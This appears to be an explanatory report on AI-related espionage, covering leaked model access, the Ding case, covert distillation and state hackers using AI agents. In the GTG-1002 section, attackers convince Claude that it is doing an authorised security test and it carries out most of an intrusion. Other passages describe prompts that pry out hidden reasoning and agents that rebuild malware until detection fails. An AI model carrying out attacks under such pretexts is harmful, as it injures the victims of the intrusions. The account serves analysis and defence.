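In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, and planned to give access only to selected organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

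SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. If this account is right, the attack on LiteLLM indirectly helped strangers reach one of the most closely guarded models in the world, through information that may not have looked valuable.

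Anthropic's account, summarised by rud.is and The Next Web, probably describes the same incident, though some details differ. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a password that lets a program use a model over the internet. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model ran without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

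Anthropic found out through an outside tip and closed the access within 90 minutes. The company said nobody obtained model weights or customer data. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking, and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The claim about hacking is hard to check, and the group had an obvious reason to play down what it had done.

The users needed Anthropic's servers to run the model, so the company could cut off their access as soon as it knew about them. It could not have done so if they had copied the weights. But two weeks of access would have been enough for a hostile government to search important software for flaws, or to collect many answers for distillation.

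### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software. He began copying some of these documents to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*, which announced his first indictment in March 2024.

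#### What he copied

The first indictment covered more than 500 files. A later one covered over 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and prosecutors described more than 2,000 pages at the trial. The figures differ because the charges grew and because the trial figure counts pages rather than files.

The documents covered most of what turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential* lists these subjects:

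- the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of the systems built around them;
- Google's systems that use graphics processors, the more common kind of AI chip;
- the software through which the chips communicate;
- the software that distributes work among thousands of chips;
- a custom network card that moves data quickly inside the supercomputer.

Ding took knowledge of how to build the machine that trains a model. He was not charged with stealing model weights. The knowledge could remain useful through several generations of models, but using it would also require engineers, money and a supply of chips.

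#### How he avoided notice

Companies use *data loss prevention* software to stop confidential files from leaving their networks. Such software may recognise a file by its label, its origin or its contents. The indictment describes how Ding got around Google's:

1. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes, an ordinary note-taking program on his company laptop.
2. He converted the notes into PDF files, which were new documents without the originals' history.
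3. He uploaded the PDFs to his personal account, a few at a time, for almost a year.

Each step resembles something an engineer might do on a normal day. The uploads also went to a Google service, which may have made them look less suspicious, though prosecutors did not say so.

Meanwhile Ding was preparing to leave. About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered to make him chief technology officer. He spent late October 2022 to late March 2023 in China, where he met investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. Google did not know about either job. On 24 November he presented Zhisuan at an investors' conference in Beijing. In a company document, Zhisuan promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

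To hide another stay in China, Ding had a colleague scan his access badge at a Google building, so the badge records showed him in an American office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern and reports that the scans happened several times.

Google detected some new uploads in early December 2023. According to the indictment, Ding told the company's investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. A few days later he downloaded the material from his earlier uploads to his own computer, and he resigned on 26 December. Google learned of the presentation in Beijing only on 29 December. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the older uploads, 19 months after he had made the first one.

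The logs had therefore contained the evidence all along, but nobody had a reason to look until news came from an investors' conference. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* correctly credits the company with detecting the theft but leaves out how late it did so.

#### From 14 convictions to seven

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury took three hours to reach its verdict, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers had argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that he had not intended to use them for his company or for China.

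In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

The decision depended largely on dates. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied in late 2023 for a Shanghai programme that recruits technical talent, and promised to help China reach the international level in computing power. They also presented evidence that he hoped to work with two government-controlled organisations. But the charged theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, and a plan he made in the autumn of 2023 does not prove what he intended when he copied the files. He downloaded them again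 in December 2023, but according to Courthouse News, the judge doubted that prosecutors had presented this download to the jury as a separate theft.

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The theft counts carried up to ten years each, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000. Mint reports that he was fined $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500.

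The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The US government has also punished companies in China. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates. Zhisuan was already defunct by then, according to Ding's lawyers. The department says MiraclePlus bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing in it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade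 secrets.

The surviving convictions in this case prove only that an engineer stole American AI technology, and the evidence suggests that he wanted to build a business in China. Even so, people often cite the case as proof that China steals such technology.

### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea earns money through remote IT jobs. To get one, a worker applies with a stolen or borrowed identity, often an American's. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it switched on, sometimes alongside dozens of others. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, so the connection appears to come from an American home.

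In January 2025 the FBI warned that some of these workers had copied their employers' source code to personal accounts and, after being found out, threatened to publish it unless they were paid. An AI company that hires programmers remotely could lose code this way even if North Korea had no particular interest in its models.

The clearest public case involving AI is at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In June 2025 American prosecutors alleged that somebody abroad had used one of these arrangements to get into the contractor's laptop and files between January and April 2024. The stolen data included technical information under military export controls. The case shows what such a worker can reach, but the contractor is not known to train its own advanced models, so it doesn't prove that any have worked inside a leading AI company. The leading companies also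 have an obvious reason not to disclose such a worker if they find one.

### Rivals in court

In the usual case of alleged theft between AI companies, a company says that an employee took its files when leaving for a competitor. Much of the alleged theft between these companies has no connection to governments.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal device after selling about $7 million of company stock and accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI said that it discovered the copying when it reviewed its logs, and that Li admitted to it. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

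Later that month xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring away staff to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI builds data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of a harassment campaign by Musk. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a revised one. She found that, even if some employees had taken files, xAI had not alleged enough to show that OpenAI encouraged them to do so or used what they took.

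Companies that supply training data have similar disputes. In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee, accusing the employee of taking more than 100 documents about customers and strategy. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had offered to have the files destroyed. Six months later, Mercor was a victim of the LiteLLM attack.

A complaint gives only one side's story, and a company may sue partly to frighten its own staff or slow down a rival. These suits are good evidence of what companies fear losing, but much weaker evidence of what anyone took unless a court has examined the files.

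### Theft or experience

Engineers who change jobs cannot forget what they have learned, and the law does not require them to. American federal law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but this protection does not cover general skill. California, where many AI companies have their offices, also refuses to enforce most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

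An engineer who moves to a new company may therefore use a general understanding of how to train a model, but may not take the old employer's code or a document with the exact settings of an unpublished experiment. An engineer who memorises a specific secret and passes it on may also be liable, though the former employer will find this much harder to prove than the copying of a file.

Courts therefore look at conduct that leaves records. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files from an internal server before he left the company and later joined Uber. He pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020, although President Trump later pardoned him. Prosecutors argued that he "took a trade secret on his way out the door", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Copying files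 just before leaving, hiding the copies and keeping a second job secret all suggest theft, and Ding did all three.

The law therefore protects documents better than ideas. If a researcher remembers that one training method works and three others fail, a new employer may save months of experiments without receiving any files. A researcher's move to a competitor is usually legal, but for a company worried about algorithmic secrets, it can be as damaging as a break-in.

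### How the attackers got in

| Case | Route | What they got | How it came to light | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Break-in to internal messaging | Discussions of new technology | Not published | None, in OpenAI's view |
| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | Guessed password on an old test account | Managers' emails, access to some source code | Microsoft noticed after about seven weeks | Russian intelligence |
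| OpenAI staff, 2024 | Phishing | Nothing reported | Outside tip | Suspected Chinese group |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, 2026 | Altered shared software | Mercor's data, amount disputed | Not published | None reported |
| Axios and OpenAI, 2026 | Altered shared software | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Public warnings about Axios | Suspected North Korean group |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractors at a supplier | Use of the model, no weights | Outside tip | None reported |
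| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's AI agent | Access to part of its systems | Hugging Face noticed; OpenAI explained | None |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Employee | More than 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers | Google learned of his start-up | Chinese companies; intent to help the government not proved |
| AI defence contractor, 2024 | Remote worker scheme | Military technical data, allegedly | Not published | North Korea, according to prosecutors |
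| xAI and Li, 2025 | Departing engineer | Confidential files, allegedly | Review of logs | None |
| Scale AI and Mercor, 2025 | Departing employee | Over 100 documents, allegedly | Not published | None |

The most common route in these 11 cases is through people with legitimate access. Employees and contractors account for five, counting the alleged North Korean worker. Two cases involved shared software, and two were break-ins by human hackers.

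This ranking may not match how often each route succeeds, because a company that sues a former employee has to describe the alleged theft in public but can often avoid disclosing that it found a foreign intelligence service in its network. The most firmly attributed state operation in the table, the one at Microsoft, was a break-in from outside.

Companies learned of several of these cases from outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic each relied on a tip, and Google reviewed Ding's records only after hearing about his presentation in Beijing. Microsoft and Hugging Face detected the intrusions through their own monitoring, and xAI apparently detected Li's copying the same way. Because companies found several of the known thefts only through tips or luck, they have probably missed others.

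## Copying a model through its public service

A rival can copy part of what a model does without breaking into anything. In a process called distillation, it puts millions of questions to the model through the same service that paying customers use, then trains its own model on the answers. In 2026 American AI companies and security agencies accused eight Chinese companies of doing this covertly and on a huge scale. The accusers published detailed descriptions and figures, but no server logs or account records that outsiders could check, and no evidence that the Chinese government ordered the campaigns.

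### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the model that learns from it the *student*. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills the student should learn, such as programming problems.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally writing out its reasoning first.
3. The developer throws away bad answers, for instance by running the code to see if it works.
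4. The student trains on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

L = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

A token the student gave a 10% probability adds about 2.3 to the sum, while one it gave 90% adds only about 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would write, including in reply to new prompts that resemble the old ones.

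Answers that include the reasoning are the most useful for copying a model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the copy learns from them how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. The original model can also grade the copy's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, and such grades can guide a model's training by trial and error.

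Distillation is common. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and academics distil models made by others. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning was built on Google's Gemini.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. A thief gets the complete model at once, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about, while a distiller gets only the behaviour that its prompts bring out. The distiller also needs a capable model of its own, and the chips and engineers to train it. It does not learn how the developer built the original model, and the developer can cut off its access.

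A copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the transcripts it was trained on contained little about those subjects. It also reports that the protections against misuse did not carry over. The company has an interest in this conclusion and gives no figures for the experiments.

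### What makes a campaign illicit

Distillation becomes illicit when the distiller hides who it is and breaks the provider's rules to get answers in bulk. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI's agreement generally forbids customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

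Chinese laboratories therefore go through resellers, called "transfer stations". According to Anthropic, these businesses open thousands of accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards. They also use stolen API keys, so a legitimate company may be paying for the traffic. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic then sees accounts that seem to be in Singapore or Japan, and has to work out which laboratory is behind them.

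Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. A laboratory that buys transcripts doesn't need an account. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

One allegation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Those requests included working passwords from several large Chinese companies, and the ones DeepSeek relayed included login details for a Russian government database. A research institution that buys model access through a cheap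 reseller runs a similar risk, because its unpublished work may reach companies it has never dealt with.

### What the accusers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025, but most of the details became public in 2026. In February of that year, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. The same month, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still attempting distillation, partly through new methods of concealment, according to Defense One (2026).

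On 23 February Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It watched the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If Anthropic describes it correctly, this is good evidence of who sent the requests, but the public cannot see the underlying data.

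The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. According to Asia Times, he wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He also wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He named no company and included no evidence. A day later, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

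In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about an alleged distillation campaign by Alibaba. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that the campaign involved 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about distillation attacks that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (the foreign brand of Zhipu). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies dated the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and listed GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

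Anthropic's September report came two days later. It covered seven companies and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
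| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

#### How large Alibaba's campaign was

Alibaba's busiest day, with nearly 3 million exchanges, was almost twice its average. That day's traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts, so each made roughly 860 requests on average, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programmer using an AI coding tool can also generate hundreds of requests in a day. A single account may therefore look fairly normal, and the campaign becomes visible only when somebody compares thousands of accounts.

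Anthropic counts roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attempt. At its average rate, Alibaba made that many exchanges about every nine minutes, and its three-month total was 15,000 times as many. This comparison can overstate the scale, because a long programming session may involve many exchanges but produce a single transcript. If each transcript took 100 exchanges, Alibaba would still have collected about 1.5 million transcripts. "Successful" presumably means that the student model improved noticeably, since nobody could reproduce all of Claude from 10,000 examples.

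Not every exchange became training data. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary assistant to help build its systems for developing models, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

The September total for Alibaba is five times the figure in the June letter, although the two periods overlap. The campaign may have grown quickly over the summer, or Anthropic may have later attributed more of the traffic to Alibaba. Without daily counts, outsiders can't tell which.

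#### What the accused say

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025 by telling reviewers at the journal *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages in its training data contained some AI-written text. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on the June letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October.

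China's commerce ministry said the American agencies' accusations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. The Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations and said Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports.

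Global Times also quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" it had climbed. Less than three months later, Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of distillers.

### Is it a state operation?

The American agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. That is a much weaker claim than saying it directed or even sponsored them, because a government can know that its companies break a foreign competitor's rules and merely tolerate it.

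In a July post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the operations as "backed by an authoritarian state", but he gave no evidence of orders, money or other support. According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy on AI. But the scale mainly shows how badly the companies wanted the data, and Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies, could pay for a campaign of this size by itself.

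Anthropic's findings give some reason to doubt that the state closely supervised these campaigns. Anthropic judged that one Moonshot customer whose requests went to Claude was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The customer uploaded surveillance data about one person, taken from a network of cameras that included some outside military facilities. DeepSeek relayed the work of engineers building a system for a Chinese police department. A security service in charge of these campaigns is unlikely to have wanted to send such material to an American company, though one part of a government often doesn't know what another is doing.

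The same cases do show that Chinese security bodies use these companies' models. If distillation improves the models, those bodies benefit whether or not they asked for the distillation. The companies are also subject to Chinese law and to a government that wants to catch up with the United States in AI. These are reasons to take the possibility of state involvement seriously, but they apply to nearly every large Chinese technology company.

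In February, Google, which also tracks state hackers, attributed the attempts to copy its models to private companies and researchers around the world. It said it had not seen any state hacking group attack its leading models directly. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require officials to find out whether foreign governments had given the distillers material help.

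### Is it theft?

The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act calls this kind of copying theft in its title, but the law is less clear. IBTimes UK points out that the allegations mostly concern breaches of service agreements and that no court has established them. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, which makes it an awkward basis for a claim over a model's answers. Trade secret law does not obviously cover answers that a company sells to anyone with an account, although the case is stronger for hidden reasoning, which the company tries to keep from its customers. The law is clearest on stolen cards and keys, since using them is fraud whatever the purpose.

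Many people in the industry worry that rules against illicit distillation will also restrict ordinary distillation. In an open letter of 24 July 2026 defending models with downloadable weights, technology companies warned against treating legitimate distillation as misappropriation. Amodei replied that he agreed with much of the letter and that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right response to distillation. He rejected a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The two sides therefore agree on more than their argument suggested, but they have not agreed on who decides which distillation is legitimate.

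Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because the companies trained their own models on books, articles and code by people who had not agreed to it. Many of those people have sued. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and a distiller could try to argue similarly that learning from a text is different from copying it. The comparison makes it harder for the American companies to argue that distillation itself is theft, though it does not excuse false identities and stolen cards.

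If distillation is a breach of contract, the provider's remedy is to close the account and sue. Calling it theft that threatens national security matters because the government can then respond with sanctions, which the bill would authorise.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models, from 3.5 to 3.7.

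Zhipu is perhaps the most suggestive case. It allegedly collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's best model and used Claude to grade them before releasing GLM-5.3. An American government centre later judged GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The order of events fits the accusation, but a company that prioritised hacking would probably have improved its model's hacking ability by other means too.

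So many companies are also unlikely to have taken this much trouble for nothing. They kept replacing thousands of banned accounts, and one tested more than 12,000 phrasings of a request to find which would make Claude reveal its reasoning.

But heavy use does not show how much the data contributed. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues on Interconnects that the benefits are uneven and that much of the use is benign. The February figures support his first point, since DeepSeek was then the best known of the three accused companies and had by far the fewest exchanges.

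A company that distills another company's model still has to gather most of its training data elsewhere and pay for the computing. Alibaba reported training its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, its 151 million exchanges with Claude would total roughly 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of that amount. This small share can still matter a great deal, because developers use such data late in training, when a model already has broad knowledge and is being trained to reason and use tools.

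Chinese companies also develop their own ideas. In July the White House accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw no evidence for this and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, but mostly the older Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, so the report does not settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3.

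Anthropic has a stake in how much Chinese models are thought to depend on American ones. It supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and every strong Chinese model looks like evidence that the restrictions do not work. The company argues that such models depend in significant part on American ones, which would preserve the case for the restrictions. Amodei's own, fairly moderate estimate is that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the leading American models, but not level with them.

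The evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese companies time and computing power, particularly in reasoning and programming. It does not support the claim that they need distillation to build good models.

### Defences and how well they work

A company that sells access to a model has to answer strangers' questions, so it cannot stop distillation completely. But it can make the answers harder to collect in bulk and less useful for training.

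When Anthropic sees signs that somebody is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that do not provide it. These identity checks raise resellers' costs but do little against stolen API keys, which belong to real customers.

*Detection across accounts* means looking for features that accounts share, such as payment methods, timing and near-identical prompts. Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together, because the reseller will otherwise replace them one at a time. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to extract reasoning.

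*Summarised reasoning* makes each answer less useful to someone copying the model. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, so honest users can no longer follow or check every step. Summaries are also not enough to prevent copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that answers and summaries still let a student model improve substantially.

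A gentler alternative is to rewrite the reasoning so that people can still use it but models learn less from it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, did this by removing the model's remarks to itself and reordering its intermediate conclusions. A large student model trained on the rewritten text scored 46.88 instead of 54.17 on a mathematics competition, a loss of 13.5%. That would hinder someone trying to copy the model but probably not stop them.

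Even these results may be too optimistic, because most researchers test a defence against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues re-examined a defence that slightly distorts the teacher's choice of words, and found that even light, easy cleaning of the answers recovered much of the accuracy the student had lost. *DistillGuard* (2026), a comparison of several defences, therefore treats its measurements as the most protection one could expect, and *The Distillation Game* (2026) proposes testing against attackers who adapt.

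The best result from actual use is Anthropic's own. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence which suggests that the data distillers harvest has fallen by around 90 to 99%. The company combined limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a new two-stage classifier, and bans and usage caps. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the system wrongly flags legitimate use less than 0.1% of the time. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue, which makes the effort more credible but doesn't confirm the exact figure.

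The percentage can only cover distillers that Anthropic has recognised. If some pass as ordinary customers, the data they collect is not counted. The range is also wide, since a distiller keeps ten times as much data after a 90% cut as after a 99% cut. A 99% cut to Alibaba's average of 1.6 million exchanges a day would leave about 16,000. If every exchange produced a usable transcript, that would still be enough for a successful attempt each day. If each transcript took 100 exchanges, collecting enough for one attempt would take two months.

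Distillers blocked by one company can also switch to another. On 30 September OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it had traced to more than 15,000 users, including a core group linked to Moonshot. The Information later reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences, and had relied heavily on it for their latest models. If this is true, Anthropic protected Claude but did little to reduce distillation overall. It would also mean that Anthropic's tighter defences were not a good test of how much Chinese models depend on American ones, because the Chinese companies kept getting answers from an American model.

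American companies would have to work together to close the gap. They share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security reports that this sharing remains limited because the companies are unsure how much antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other.

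## How hackers working for states use AI

In 2025 and 2026, state-linked groups moved from using AI to prepare attacks to letting it carry out large parts of them. People still choose the targets, and most of the techniques are old. The main changes are that intrusions are faster and a small team can attack many more organisations at once.

### More convincing phishing emails

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) notes that, until recently, most documented uses of AI by attackers were preparation, such as writing phishing emails, fixing code and researching flaws. A language model removes the clumsy English that used to expose many foreign phishing emails. It can also read a professor's publications and write an email that refers to them, which the Mabna hackers had to do by hand.

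Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Of those who received emails that AI had researched and written, 54% clicked on the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate for generic phishing emails was 12%. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough. They suggest that AI was about as persuasive as an expert and much cheaper, so attackers can now afford to send a tailored email to every member of a faculty.

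This may help explain why phishing started a larger share of the intrusions that Microsoft investigated in the year to June 2026. The published figures do not show how many of the phishing emails AI wrote.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed unusual activity by users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It attributed the activity to a Chinese state group and called the campaign GTG-1002. Knutsson's *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* reports that the hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and got into a small number of them. The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* describes the targets as about 30 individuals at such organisations.

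The hackers gave Claude the work in small, harmless-looking pieces and told it that it was helping with an authorised security test. Claude examined the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote programs to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few major decisions. This figure measures how much labour the hackers saved, not how much each step mattered. The human choice of targets may have mattered more than thousands of automated requests.

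Claude also made up some credentials and mistook public information for secrets. Attackers can easily detect a made-up password by trying it, but somebody has to read the documents to find out that Claude misjudged which ones are valuable. Such misjudgements therefore hinder a spy more than an extortionist, who only needs files the victim wants back.

#### Whether the report was marketing

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's first report on the campaign because it named no victims and included no indicators of compromise, details such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check whether the same hackers attacked them. Outsiders also could not check the 80–90% figure. Some critics considered the report an advertisement that used the spies' interest in Anthropic's model to show how capable it was. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused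 Anthropic of scaring people to get open models regulated out of existence.

Anthropic argues that it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services. It also hopes such reports will help other developers recognise similar activity and give governments a clearer view of the threat. Its September 2026 report partly answers the critics, since it names the attackers' malicious programs and includes indicators of compromise.

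CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the Russian security firm Kaspersky have since described the same division of labour, in which a person sets the goals and a model chooses the commands. They saw it in 2026, in campaigns that mostly did not depend on Claude. All three sell security products, but they compete with each other and have no interest in promoting Anthropic's model. Their reports make the central claim about GTG-1002 credible, although nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the percentage.

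In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 on its own scale, although the campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The company thought the campaign was riskier because the software around the model let the model move from one stage of the attack to the next. By September 2026, every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated had adopted this way of working.

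### GTG-20006 and malware that AI rebuilds

The Russian-speaking operator in GTG-20006, whom Anthropic cautiously links to Midnight Blizzard, used AI at every stage of an espionage campaign. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, scans and live operations, though the hackers may not have got into all of them. The targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The hackers took mail from at least eight organisations, including a military education institute.

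The main novelty was an automated response to detection. Security products often recognise malicious software by features of files analysts have seen before. Once a product recognises a program, its authors have to change it, which used to take skilled work. In GTG-20006, AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's programs, then altered and rebuilt the detected ones until they no longer raised an alarm. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

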